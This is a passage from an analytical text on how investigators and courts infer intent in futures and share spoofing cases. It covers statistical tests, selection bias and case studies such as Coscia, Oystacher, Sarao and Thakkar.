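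Any measure of suspect orders needs a baseline. Comparison with the trader's other orders allows for personal habits, and comparison with other people's orders allows for the state of the market. Oystacher's ordinary orders in crude oil had an average fill rate of 36.52%. In his flips, the rate was 4.03% on the side he cancelled and 69.06% on the side he then traded. Comparisons with other traders work best between orders of similar size, at a similar distance from the touch, in similar conditions. Otherwise, a low fill rate may only reflect that the suspect orders were further from the touch.

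### An invented example

Suppose a trader placed 300 large orders in a month and cancelled all of them. The trader cancelled 240 of them within two seconds after one of the trader's small orders on the opposite side filled. These small orders filled about once a minute.

If the fills arrived at random and independently of the cancellations, the chance of at least one fill in any two-second window would be 1 − e^(−2/60), or about 3.3%. Coincidence would then account for about 10 of the 300 cancellations, give or take about three, compared with the actual 240.

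Fills and cancellations both bunch together when the market is busy, and the defence might fairly argue that this produces some matches by coincidence. But even with a fill every ten seconds, coincidence would explain only about 54 matches. A better check is to keep the real fill times, shift all the cancellation times by the same random few minutes, and count the matches again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many matches the trader's busy periods would produce if fills and cancellations were unrelated.

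So the trader was almost certainly cancelling large orders because small ones had filled. This doesn't prove spoofing, because a market maker who raises both quotes whenever a small offer fills, cancelling the old bid each time, could also produce 240 matches out of 300.

The trader's behaviour after cancelling is more informative. The market maker still wants to buy and should soon place a new bid, whereas a spoofer who has sold no longer needs one. The investigator can therefore calculate a replacement rate, which is the share of cancelled large orders that the trader replaces within, say, five seconds with a similar order on the same side. Repricing is a good explanation if the trader replaced 216 of the 240 orders, but a poor one if the trader replaced 12.

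Even this isn't conclusive. An honest market maker may stop bidding after reaching a position limit, and a spoofer may immediately place another large order to start the next cycle. Investigators can learn more by checking whether the replacements ever trade and what happened to the 60 large orders that don't fit the pattern. If the trader cancelled those 60 as soon as somebody began to fill them, an innocent explanation is harder to believe.

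### How much a pattern should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a piece of evidence. In its odds form it is:

odds of spoofing after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the trader was spoofing ÷ probability of the evidence if not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that, before looking at the timing, an investigator thinks one in 100 traders with this much cancelled volume is spoofing, which gives odds of 1 to 99. If 90% of spoofers and 30% of honest traders would show the link between fills and cancellations, the likelihood ratio is 3. Finding the link raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

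A low replacement rate raises the probability of spoofing further. If 80% of the spoofers who show the link fail to replace their orders, compared with 4% of the honest traders who show it, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds of spoofing become 60 to 99, a probability of about 38%. That is a good reason to investigate further but not enough for a civil case, which needs more than 50%. Evidence ten times likelier to come from a spoofer, perhaps a message to a colleague, would raise the probability to 86%.

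These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the arithmetic shows why 240 against 10 looked more decisive than it was. That comparison ruled out coincidence, but the most likely defence is that the trader had a lawful reason to cancel after a fill. The 20 can be multiplied by the 3 because the 4% in the second step is the share of honest traders who show the link and still don't replace their orders. Two measures of the same habit can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

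The same reasoning supports Mr Justice Baker's decision in *Burford* to reject Professor Mitts's view that repeated cancellation is strong evidence of intent. If an honest seller of a falling share might cancel just as often, the likelihood ratio for repetition alone may be close to one. More repetitions are stronger evidence that the trader has a habit of cancelling, but not that the habit has a manipulative purpose.

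### Choosing episodes by the features that are meant to prove the case

Suppose the investigator had begun by searching for large, fully visible orders that the trader cancelled within two seconds of a fill on the opposite side of the market. Every episode found would have those features whether or not the trader was spoofing, so their likelihood ratio would be exactly one, and presenting those features to a court as a striking pattern would be circular.

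An active, honest trader can produce many such episodes. If a market maker enters 100,000 large orders and 0.3% of them happen to meet every condition, the search will return 300 examples that look just like spoofing.

This problem arose in the FCA's case against Urra and his colleagues. The Upper Tribunal recorded that the features the FCA offered as signs of abuse were also the criteria it had used to pick the 233 episodes. Before that hearing, Leonard and colleagues had asked how the FCA chose its examples and whether its "sample" of ten was a real sample or just the ten strongest. They also thought that trading that does not fit the pattern should be given proper weight.

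A filter can still produce evidence. The investigator can apply it to every other trader in the market and compare how often it flags each one. Features that were not used in the selection keep their full value as evidence, so it makes sense to leave some out of the filter. The investigator can also fix the filter's definition using one set of days and test it on another, then report how the results change with stricter or looser thresholds.

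### *CFTC v. Oystacher*: a pattern against a change of mind

Other traders noticed Oystacher's orders before they knew who was placing them. Citadel Securities, which was losing money in a stock index future, built a program called the Pull-Swipe Detector. It flagged cases where more than half the visible quantity on one side disappeared just before a trade of at least 200 contracts on the opposite side. Citadel sent the results to the CFTC, which matched the activity to Oystacher. The detector led to a suspect from anonymous data, but nobody reported how many of its alerts were false.

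Bessembinder reasoned that if Oystacher had meant his orders to trade and kept changing his mind because of surprises, there would be no regular pattern in the seconds before a flip. If he was spoofing, he would have been building up one side of the book. Five seconds before a flip in crude oil, he was entering 17 contracts per second on the side he was about to cancel, rising to 74 per second in the last second. Over the same few seconds, the share of those orders that were icebergs fell from 56% to about 2%.

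This was a good test, but it overlooked a way that an honest trader could also leave a pattern. The trader's change of mind might depend on something that regularly follows a large order, such as a queue forming behind it.

The comparison with other traders was the strongest part of the evidence. In most of these markets, around 99% of accounts never flipped. In the stock index future in December 2013 and January 2014, Oystacher cancelled about 1.67 million contracts in flips, while everyone else combined cancelled 387,000. He stood out less in the share of his executed trades that came from flips, which was 33.2% in that future in June 2013, compared with 27.9% for another trader.

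The speed of the flips is harder to interpret because Oystacher used a "wash blocker", an exchange function that prevents people from trading with themselves. When he entered an order that would have traded against one of his own, the software automatically cancelled the older one. A gap of a millisecond therefore shows how the software worked. The CFTC responded that he had deliberately set it up this way, so that people who had joined his orders would trade against him before they saw those orders disappear.

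The way the CFTC selected orders partly determined some of the other figures. It narrowed 28,642 flipped orders to the 5,296 it charged by keeping those that were fully visible, at least doubled the quantity in the book, did not set a new best price and were cancelled by Oystacher in under a second. Given that one-second limit, their average duration of 0.54 to 0.66 seconds is unsurprising. The full set of flips is better evidence of speed. In that set, his cancelled orders in crude oil lasted 1.40 seconds on average, compared with 3.74 seconds for his ordinary cancelled orders. Even in the full set, the fill rate is low partly because the orders were chosen for having been cancelled.

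Daniel Fischel, the defence expert, accused Bessembinder of selection bias, of drawing conclusions about individual orders from averages, and of reinterpreting tests that failed. The last criticism had some merit. When Bessembinder found no build-up in the final second for Treasury note futures in February 2016, he widened the window to 30 seconds, counted only the visible contracts, and found a slower version of the same pattern. A slower pattern was plausible because Oystacher's firm had limited his trading by then. But the result is weaker evidence because Bessembinder chose the window after a narrower one had failed.

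Judge Amy St. Eve found Bessembinder persuasive. He had confined his conclusions to the days he studied and did not claim that an average described every order. She thought Fischel had explained the features one at a time and often ignored their combined effect. Even so, she refused a preliminary injunction in July 2016 because the firm's new limits on order size and a one-second delay on flips made further violations before trial unlikely. She left liability to a jury.

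The judge rejected an argument that the CFTC needed direct evidence of intent. According to Clifford Chance's *US court determines that circumstantial evidence can prove manual spoofing of futures* (2016), she held that alleging trading patterns and market data was enough at that stage. In December, before a jury heard the case, Oystacher and his firm agreed to a consent order with a $2.5 million penalty. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Trader Igor B. Oystacher and 3Red Trading LLC* (2016) describes the order as finding that he entered and cancelled orders he never intended to fill. Because the case settled, the measures were not tested at trial.

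### *SEC v. Lek Securities* and Avalon: ruling out market making

The Avalon evidence did reach a jury. Hendershott called the side of a loop with more orders "loud" and the other side "quiet". About two million loops met his conditions on timing and imbalance. He then kept only those in which at least three times as many shares traded on the quiet side as on the loud side, and in which no loud order was placed more than a second after the quiet side had finished. That left 675,504 loops, which made up less than 5% of Avalon's trading volume but more than 45% of its trading revenue.

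The filter had already selected for low fill rates on the loud side, so the further tests mattered more. One compared the loud side with the trader's position at the start of each loop. A market maker who already owns shares usually wants to sell some, and so places more sell orders. Someone who is layering places more buy orders instead, to get a better price for the shares. The loud side was the buying side in 88% of the loops that Avalon started owning shares, and the selling side in 89% of those it started with a short position. Hendershott's filters did not require this pattern, and it is hard to reconcile with ordinary market making.

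His test of price movements was weaker. In 62% of the loops where the loud orders were bids, the midpoint between the best bid and offer had risen by the time the quiet sales happened. He compared this with the 50% expected by chance. But an offer waiting in the book tends to fill when buyers are pushing the price up, so the figure might exceed 50% without any layering. A fairer benchmark would have been the figure for similar sales with no loud orders on the other side.

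The broker, Lek Securities, tried to exclude Hendershott's evidence. Its expert, David Ross, objected that the thresholds came from no statute or published article, that ten-to-one ratios would have produced far fewer loops, and that most of Avalon's trading fell outside the filter. Judge Denise Cote rejected the charge of selection bias because Hendershott had made no claim about the rest of the trading. She was right that he didn't need a representative sample to describe the loops. Her reasoning doesn't answer the separate objection about circularity, which only tests like the one on opening positions can answer.

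The judge excluded most of Ross's evidence but let him present two calculations that favoured Avalon. Its loud orders had stayed in the market for an average of 10.18 seconds, and 56.5% of them were at the best price or improved on it, so they were at real risk of trading. In reply, Hendershott split up the second figure to show that only 22.1% of loud orders improved on the best price, compared with 61.4% of quiet ones.

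The judge allowed Hendershott to testify that the trading was consistent with layering, but not that anyone had intended to manipulate the market, which was for the jurors to decide. In November 2019, the SEC announced that the jurors had found Avalon and its two principals liable for the layering and for a second scheme involving share options. An appeals court upheld the judgment in June 2022, with penalties of $7.5 million for each defendant, according to the SEC.

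### The acquittal of Andre Flotron

Flotron traded precious metals futures at UBS. Prosecutors alleged that he had spoofed for more than five years, using large orders on one side and what the law firm Dechert describes as iceberg-type orders on the other. As alleged, this was the pattern that had persuaded Judge St. Eve. Two former UBS traders were also cooperating witnesses for the prosecution, and one said that Flotron had trained him to spoof.

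Greenberg Traurig's *GT secures spoofing acquittal in Flotron*, an account by Flotron's own lawyers, says defence experts testified that the government was "cherry-picking" a fraction of his trading. According to K&L Gates, one expert found that Chan, a cooperating witness, cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate, and that Flotron was much more successful at getting large orders filled. The prosecutor called this a distraction and said that the other trades were "the days you walk into a bank and don't rob it".

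The prosecutor was right that honest orders don't excuse dishonest ones. But unlike a bank robbery, a single spoof order can look exactly like a genuine one. Working out how often Flotron's normal business would have produced the same sequence requires the trades that prosecutors leave out.

The jury acquitted him on 25 April 2018. Law360's *Ex-Trader's Acquittal Shines Spotlight On Evidence Of Intent* (2018) reported legal experts' view that the case illustrated the risk of prosecuting without more direct evidence of intent. That may be so, but the jury could have acquitted him even if the trading data had convinced them that he spoofed. The court had already dismissed six other counts, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Andre Flotron* (2018), and A&O Shearman's *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges* (2018) says this was because prosecutors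 had brought them in the wrong place. Only conspiracy was left, so jurors would have had to acquit Flotron if they doubted he had agreed with anyone else to spoof.

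## Reading purpose from a program and its instructions

Traders who enter orders by hand can say that they wanted an order to trade and then changed their minds. This defense is harder to make for a rule-based algorithm, because somebody decided when it would cancel orders before it placed any. The rules still need interpreting, because every market maker's program contains instructions to cancel. Lawyers for Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted under the American spoofing ban, argued that the instructions in his program were no different.

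### Coscia's two programs

Coscia had traded futures since 1988 and ran a high-frequency firm, Panther Energy Trading. In August 2011 he started using two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, which Jeremiah Park had built to his instructions. Each program placed a small order on one side of the order book and layered large orders on the other. Once the small order filled, the program repeated the pattern with the sides switched to close the position. In about ten weeks Coscia entered more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

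Judge Ripple described one round of trading in copper futures. A quoted price of 32755 meant $3.2755 a pound, and a tick was a change of 5 in the quoted price, worth $12.50 on a 25,000-pound contract.

| Stage | Small order | Large orders, in sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sell 5 at 32755, above the market price | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | Coscia sells 5 at 32755 |
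| Buying back | Buy 5 at 32750 | Sell at 32770, then 32765, 184 contracts in all | Coscia buys 5 at 32750 and the program cancels the large orders |

In the first stage, the large bids rose one tick at a time until they were one tick below his offer, and somebody then bought his five contracts. The two stages together took about two-thirds of a second and earned one tick on five contracts, or $62.50 before costs. He had briefly offered to sell about $15 million worth of copper to make that profit.

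The program cancelled the large orders if a set time had passed, if any of them began to fill, or if the small order filled completely. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), which penalised Coscia for trading oil futures on ICE Futures Europe, a London exchange, gives more detail. The timer ran for about 300 milliseconds and applied to small and large orders alike, but the rule on partial fills favoured the small order. If somebody took a few lots of one large order, the program cancelled what was left of all the large orders, whereas a partial fill of the small order left the large ones in place.

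The program also started only when the best prices had stayed still for a minimum time, the spread was wide enough, and the quantity at those prices was within set limits. Large orders were less likely to trade by accident in a quiet market. But an ordinary market maker also prefers a wide spread and a steady price, so these conditions are weak evidence of manipulative intent.

### "Like a decoy"

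Most of what Coscia told his programmer, Park, was mundane. *Artificial Intent* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019) cites an instruction to bid for ten contracts if the market was two ticks wide. But Park testified that Coscia also asked for the program to act "like a decoy" and wanted to use it to "pump" the market, which Park understood to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. He said the programs were designed to keep the large orders from filling.

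Park's evidence mattered because it explained the purpose of the program's rules. A rule that cancels an order after a partial fill could be there to limit risk, but a trader who places an order as a decoy doesn't want it filled at all. Park did not say that Coscia had confessed, and according to prosecutors in a later case, he testified that Coscia never suggested he was doing anything wrong. The Seventh Circuit later confirmed that believing the conduct was allowed would not have been a defence.

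Before the criminal case, Coscia told the CFTC he had noticed, over years of watching the screen, that more trading took place when one side of the book was larger than the other. He said he therefore made a program that would create a lopsided market. He was admitting that he wanted the large orders to have an effect, but not that he wanted to avoid trading them. When the CFTC asked why the program cancelled large orders that were at risk of filling but had no similar rule for small ones, he replied that this was just how it was programmed. At trial he said the rule reduced risk and was common sense.

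Coscia also told the jury that he had no preference about which side filled. *United States of America v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2021), the decision refusing him a new trial, recounts how the government tested this claim. Hendrik Bessembinder, later the CFTC's expert against Oystacher, testified that more than ten times as many contracts had traded on the small orders as on the large ones. An indifferent trader would expect a split closer to even. The program's order records also contained pairs of failed cancellations, in which the program had tried to cancel a large order milliseconds after it had completely filled.

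An honest market maker can also be too slow to cancel an order, so a failed cancellation doesn't show motive by itself. But it does weaken the defence's best evidence, that more than 8,000 large orders filled in full or in part. If some of those orders traded while the program was cancelling them, their fills are poor evidence that Coscia wanted to trade them.

### Statistics that repeat the design

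John Redman, ICE's director of compliance, testified that Coscia had placed 24,814 large orders on the exchange and traded on 0.5% of them, compared with about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. Redman's team usually saw people place orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at a single rate. Coscia was the only trader they examined whose large and small orders had completely different cancellation rates. On the Chicago exchange, 0.08% of his large orders and 35.61% of his small ones were filled.

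The FCA counted Coscia's orders differently. In Brent crude oil futures, 0.1% of his large orders filled completely and another 3.4% partly filled before the program cancelled them, so 3.5% traded at all. Of his small orders, 44.5% filled completely and 18.5% partly. Redman's percentages fall between the FCA's figures for complete fills and for orders that traded at all, as they would if he had measured volume, though the two sets of figures also cover slightly different trading. An investigator needs to know which measure a witness is using, because 0.1% and 3.5% give rather different impressions of the risk Coscia was taking.

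These figures confirm that the program worked as intended, but they aren't fully independent evidence of Coscia's purpose. An order that lasts a third of a second and is cancelled at the first partial fill will seldom trade completely. Similarly, only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders, because the program cancelled them on a timer. A jury that had accepted Park's description of the rules would learn little more about purpose from their results.

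The prosecution also relied on an "order-to-trade ratio" of 1,592%, against 91% to 264% for other firms. This was the average size of Coscia's orders (39.8 lots) divided by the average size of his trades (2.5 lots), not the ratio of contracts entered to contracts traded. The measure's obvious weakness is that one order often fills in several trades, because counterparties want smaller amounts. The FCA reported that the average displayed order in Brent was two lots, so anyone who displayed 40 would probably have had a high ratio, even if they had wanted every lot to trade.

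Ripple explained in 2021 that the trial's 96% figure for Coscia's share of Brent futures cancellations on ICE covered only large orders cancelled after a small order had traded on the opposite side. The 2017 appeal decision had wrongly described it as his share of all Brent futures cancellations over two months. The exchange had also miscounted. Coscia made 14,141 of the cancellations that fit the narrower description and everyone else made 1,328, so his share was 91%. His lawyers calculated that he was responsible for 0.066% of Brent cancellations of every kind.

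The court thought the counting error was too small to have changed the verdict, and it was probably right, given Park's evidence. But the cases came from a surveillance tool that looked for a suspicious pattern of trading. The 91% therefore shows how unusual Coscia was in following that pattern, but not whether the pattern had an innocent explanation.

### The defence that every order could have traded

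Coscia's main defence was that his orders were real. Anyone could trade against them, some people did, and he honoured every trade. His lawyers cited *United States v. Radley*, a Texas case about propane, in which a judge found that bids were not misleading because the bidders were willing and able to complete the trades.

The Seventh Circuit replied that Coscia had confused illusory orders with an illusion of market movement. It distinguished *Radley* because nobody in that case had developed a program that used large orders to move the price while taking steps to avoid trading them. The word "willing" supports the distinction, because Coscia was able to honour the large orders, and did so when he had to, but his program withdrew them as soon as anybody started to accept them.

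Coscia had a better argument about the cancellation rules. Kim, McGill and colleagues (2018), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, addressed each rule in turn. High-frequency traders often put short time limits on their orders because prices can change quickly; the price of gold futures had once changed 89 times in a second. A "partial-fill" order cancels its remainder once a chosen quantity has traded. A fill-or-kill order cancels unless it can fill completely and immediately. Traders place stop-loss orders, which sell if the price reaches a set level, hoping never to need them. Even the government's witnesses had called each of Coscia's conditions routine.

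The appeal court answered that a lawful trader cancels an order only if some later condition is met, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to fill. Kim and colleagues objected that Coscia's program also cancelled orders only if one of three later conditions was met. Taken literally, the court's distinction does not separate his orders from lawful ones.

The government replied in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Cronan and Ellickson, 2018) that traders who use the lawful order types want a trade of some kind if certain conditions are met. Coscia, however, counted a large order as successful only if it was cancelled without trading. On this view, the occasional fills were failures of his plan. According to SCOTUSblog's *Coscia v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 14 May 2018, without deciding who was right.

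### When a condition shows a fixed purpose

Coscia's program would cancel a large order when its timer ran out, when the small order filled, or when somebody began to take the large order. The large order could therefore trade completely only if someone took all of it before the cancellation reached the exchange. A fill-or-kill order may last no longer, but it is cancelled because a complete trade was impossible. A stop-loss order waits for a price and then trades.

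This is suggestive but not conclusive. A market maker might also replace its quotes every 300 milliseconds and withdraw them after a partial fill, in case the buyer had better information. All its orders might then end in a complete fill or a cancellation by rule, as Coscia's did. But the market maker will usually offer a similar quantity again.

The next step in Coscia's program is therefore more revealing. In the copper example, the program had large bids at prices up to 32750. After selling five contracts, it cancelled those bids and entered a new one at 32750 to buy five back. Coscia was still willing to buy at that price, but in a far smaller quantity than he had just displayed.

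The FCA's example from Brent has the same feature and includes the timing. The program bid for 17 lots at $115.86 and then offered 122 lots at $115.89, 85 at $115.88 and 54 at $115.87. Within three milliseconds of the last offer, it had bought its 17 lots. It cancelled all three offers over the next 31 milliseconds. Then, 33 milliseconds after withdrawing the 85 lots at $115.88, it offered 17 lots at the same price. It sold them for a profit of $340 in well under a second.

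If Coscia had wanted to sell 85 lots at $115.88, he had no obvious reason to withdraw them and offer 17 at the same price a moment later. He could have left the first offer alone and kept its place in the queue. A desire either to buy or to sell could explain why he cancelled one side when the other filled, but not why one side was several times as large as the other.

Some lawful orders are still hard to distinguish from spoofing. Kim and colleagues described a trader who bids for 100 contracts and programs the order to cancel once two have traded. The government could answer that this trader does want a trade, but the trader plans not to buy the other 98 contracts. If those are there to make the order book look fuller, the order is closer to spoofing than either side had reason to admit. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted that both sides agreed at the appeal hearing that acceptable programs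 can be designed to avoid execution, and complained that the decision drew no bright line between those programs and Coscia's.

There may be no bright-line test, but some conditions in a program are much better evidence of manipulative intent than others. A rule that responds to a change in price is weak evidence because honest traders need it too. A rule that responds to the chance that the order will trade is stronger evidence, particularly if the same trader's orders on the other side of the market don't have it. The evidence is stronger still if the program then places a much smaller order at the same price.

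### The British case against the same program

The FCA reached its decision in July 2013, more than two years before the American trial. The decision covered six weeks of trading in Brent, gas oil and US crude oil on ICE, under section 118(5). Although the charge did not require an intent to manipulate, the FCA found that Coscia had acted deliberately and cited the algorithm's design as evidence. The FCA's newsletter *Market Watch 44* (2013) described the algorithm as "purposefully aiming to induce" others to trade.

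Because Coscia admitted using the algorithm and settled early, nobody had to argue about thousands of individual orders. Each sequence of orders followed the same rules, so one explanation of the rules covered every sequence. The FCA added that his large orders typically made up 75% of the quantity within five ticks of the best price, which explains why other traders would react to them.

He paid the FCA $903,176, made up of his $279,920 profit on ICE, interest, and a penalty based on three times the profit, less a 30% discount for settling. The CFTC and CME Group announced their own sanctions at the same time. Cleary Gottlieb reported a total of about $4.5 million and a one-year trading ban from the CFTC. He was still prosecuted in Chicago, where a jury convicted him on all twelve counts of spoofing and commodities fraud. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

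### Navinder Sarao's requests

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from his home in Britain. Unlike Coscia, he began with commercially available trading software that included automated functions, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015). He then asked for additions, and his requests became evidence of what he wanted the program to do. In its civil complaint, the CFTC (2015) dated the start of the scheme to June 2009, when he began to have an automated system designed.

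One addition was a "cancel if close" function, which withdrew an order when the market price approached it. Lincoln Daily News reported that people in the market thought such orders could easily be suspect. An order placed away from the best current price normally trades only when the price reaches it, so a trader who cancels as the price approaches has almost no chance of trading. He might say that he wanted to catch a sudden jump in price, too fast for the function to react. That explanation would be reasonable for an occasional order, but strange for large orders that he kept in the market for hours.

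Sarao's layering program kept several large offers a few ticks from the best price for hours by moving them up and down with the market. It was running on 6 May 2010, the day of the "Flash Crash", when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the sworn complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, his offers made up between 20% and 29% of the sell side of the order book from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. He made about $879,018 that day.

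The authorities said his trading contributed to the crash but did not blame him for it outright. His purpose can be proved without settling how much his trading moved the price, because a program that keeps large orders where they are unlikely to be filled is evidence of how he meant to use them.

Sarao later went to Edge Financial Technologies, a Chicago firm that, according to the Department of Justice (2018), developed custom trading software and order types for its clients. He wanted a function that would move his order to the back of the queue at its price whenever another order joined behind it. Such a request is stronger evidence of intent than a high cancellation rate, because repeatedly giving up a place in the queue makes sense mainly for someone who wants others to see the order but not trade with it.

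Sarao was extradited and pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, so no jury weighed these requests against him. His plea did not settle whether Edge's founder, Jitesh Thakkar, who built the software, shared his client's intent.

### Athena Capital and the last two seconds

Evidence of how a program was designed can also matter when the suspect orders are executed. In October 2014 the SEC issued an order against Athena Capital Research, a New York high-frequency trading firm, over its trading in Nasdaq-listed shares between June and December 2009.

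Nasdaq sets its closing prices in an auction at the end of the day. Shortly beforehand, it announces any imbalance in the orders, such as orders to buy more shares than are offered for sale. Athena would then enter an order to sell in the auction and buy the shares it needed in the ordinary market. This was a sensible way to cover the sale, but Athena's algorithm did much of the buying in the last two seconds before the close, when its trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares. The buying raised the closing price, and so the price Athena received in the auction.

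The timing alone is ambiguous, because a firm could also wait until the last moment to hold the shares for less time and have the latest information about the imbalance. Athena's internal emails made this explanation less convincing. Staff called the strategy "Gravy", reminded each other to do it in sufficient size, and described its effect on prices as "owning the game". If Athena had bought the shares only to cover its auction order, it would have wanted to limit the effect on the price, since pushing the price up made the shares more expensive to buy.

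Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the theory. Athena might have had an argument, since the court in the later *Wilson* case found that a price isn't artificial just because a trader wanted to move it with real orders. Against a spoofer, a regulator can point to orders that the trader didn't want filled. Without such orders, the regulator has to rely more on messages about why the firm traded as it did.

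### What to collect

An investigator should ask for the following early, before anyone updates the program or deletes old files.

- Specifications: the trader's requests, flow charts, drafts, invoices and the programmer's questions. They may give the reason for a cancellation rule, which the code usually won't.
- The code and its version history, including proof of which version was running on each day. If somebody added a cancellation rule just after a large order had filled at a loss, the date may help to explain it, although an honest trader might also respond to a loss by tightening the rules.
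- Parameters, with the date of every change and the name of whoever made it. The same code can make markets or spoof, depending on the order sizes, time limits and distances from the touch that someone enters. Coscia's program would have looked much more innocent with equal quantities on both sides.
- Test results and simulations. It is worth finding out whether anyone measured the profit from large orders that filled, or only the effect of large orders on small ones. As Starkweather and Nelken point out, a rule-based program gives an unambiguous result for a given set of market conditions, so an expert can run it again with one rule removed. Recorded data will not show how other traders would have reacted to the change.
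- The program's own logs, including cancellations that the exchange rejected because the order had already traded.
- Messages to programmers, colleagues, brokers and exchanges. Complaints that large orders are filling deserve particular attention, as do nicknames for a strategy and any explanation that the trader gave before an investigation began.

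## Whose intent counts: trader, programmer, firm or broker

Even when spoofing is a program's only plausible use, an investigator has to find a person who meant to use it that way. Michael Coscia was easy to identify as that person because he ran the firm, specified the program and switched it on. In a larger business, one employee may write the code and another choose the order sizes, while the orders reach the exchange under a broker's name.

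### The person running the program

Exchange records attach an identifier to every order, but the identifier may belong to a whole desk. Under reporting rules that the EU introduced in 2018 and Britain kept, an investment firm tells its regulator which person or algorithm within the firm made the trading decision. If it was an algorithm, the investigator needs the firm's internal records to find out who was in charge of it that day and who last changed its settings.

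Traders can also hide a scheme by splitting it between accounts. Mingran Wang, the hedge fund founder who pleaded guilty in June 2026, allegedly placed his spoof orders through one broker and his genuine orders through three accounts at another, often using one in his wife's name. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, investigators also found notes on his computer about how to hide the pattern. Wang does not appear to have used an algorithm, but the method would work just as well with one. Most measures of spoofing compare large orders with small orders on the opposite side, which can't be done until somebody connects the accounts.

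A user can be guilty without understanding the code. Guilt depends on whether they knew how the program treated its large orders and wanted it to do that. The settings are often the best evidence. Someone who enters 400 lots for one side and ten for the other, and turns on a rule that cancels the 400 when the ten have traded, has made the important decisions even if a contractor wrote the rule. A user who only starts a colleague's program each morning hasn't made those decisions, but they might learn what it does by watching the screen for an afternoon, and their reasons for continuing to run it would then be open to question.

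A user who deliberately avoids learning what an algorithm does may be treated as knowing it, unlike one who never thought to ask. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court equated deliberate blindness with knowledge if a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A trader who tells the programmer not to explain the cancellation rule might meet that test. But the test establishes only knowledge, and a spoofing charge also requires intent.

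### Jitesh Thakkar and the tool he built

Jitesh Thakkar's firm, Edge Financial Technologies, built the function that sent Navinder Sarao's orders to the back of the queue. In 2018, prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy to spoof and with two counts of aiding and abetting spoofing. The law firm Perkins Coie (2019) described this as the first time the Department of Justice had prosecuted anyone other than a trader for a spoofing-based crime.

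The trial began in Chicago on 1 April 2019, and Sarao testified for the government. Within days the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, because the prosecution had not produced enough evidence that he and Sarao had agreed to commit a crime. The jury then deadlocked on the other two counts, with ten of the twelve jurors reportedly for acquittal. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the government decided not to retry Thakkar.

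Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime. A programmer and a buyer can agree on a software purchase without agreeing on how the buyer will use the software, and the programmer has no particular reason to ask.

Aiding and abetting doesn't require an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the prosecution must show that the defendant did something to further the crime, intending to help it happen and knowing in advance what it would involve. Sarao had admitted spoofing, and Thakkar had supplied him with software, so the dispute was over whether Thakkar knew what the software was for. Perkins Coie wrote that it would be enough if he "knew or had reason to know", but that standard is looser than *Rosemond*, because a programmer who should have guessed the purpose but didn't has not intended to help with a crime.

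The tool's strange design was better evidence against Sarao than against Thakkar, because Sarao knew why he wanted it and Thakkar would have had to infer the purpose from a specification. A programmer who knows markets well might do so easily, and a prosecutor could fairly use that market knowledge as evidence. But traders ask for unusual tools, and a programmer who gets no share of the trading profits has less reason to want a spoofing scheme to succeed.

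Coscia told his programmer, Jeremiah Park, much more. If a client asks for a decoy and the programmer keeps building, a jury has some evidence of the programmer's intent. Questions the programmer asked about a rule, or deliberately didn't ask, would also help to show it.

The Supreme Court has since made it harder to hold suppliers responsible for their customers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gunmakers had aided illegal sales because they knew some dealers were supplying traffickers. The Court ruled that this knowledge was not enough, since an accomplice must take part in a crime as something they want to bring about. Makers of software for general sale should therefore be fairly safe from liability as accomplices. Building a function for one client, after discussing how that client trades, is closer to participation, so another case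 like Thakkar's is still possible, but the prosecution would need evidence of those discussions.

If the trading had been in shares, the SEC could have brought an easier civil case. Section 20(e) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the agency sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation. The corresponding provision for futures covers only those who help "willfully".

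### The firm in American law

American law holds a firm liable for its employees' misconduct almost automatically. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a firm can be guilty of a crime that its agent commits within the scope of the job. In criminal cases, courts usually also ask whether the employee meant at least partly to benefit the firm, but this is seldom in doubt when a trader trades with the firm's money.

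The Commodity Exchange Act has its own rule for futures, which treats the act of anyone working for a firm, within the scope of their employment, as the firm's act. In *Rosenthal v. CFTC* (1986), the Seventh Circuit read this as strict liability, so the firm is liable even if its managers knew nothing and did nothing wrong.

Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency trading firm in New York, accepted responsibility in November 2019 for spoofing by its traders. Three traders on one of its teams had spoofed share index futures between March 2012 and December 2013, and two of them had already pleaded guilty. Tower agreed to pay about $67 million and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the firm keeps to the terms. The authorities did not have to show that anyone above the team knew about or approved of the spoofing.

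In September 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay more than $920 million to settle a case covering about eight years of spoofing by traders in precious metals and US Treasury markets. The bank admitted the conduct almost two years before a jury convicted Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, its best-known traders, who were still denying wrongdoing when it settled. Two other former JPMorgan metals traders had already pleaded guilty, and under American law one employee's crime can be enough to make the firm criminally liable.

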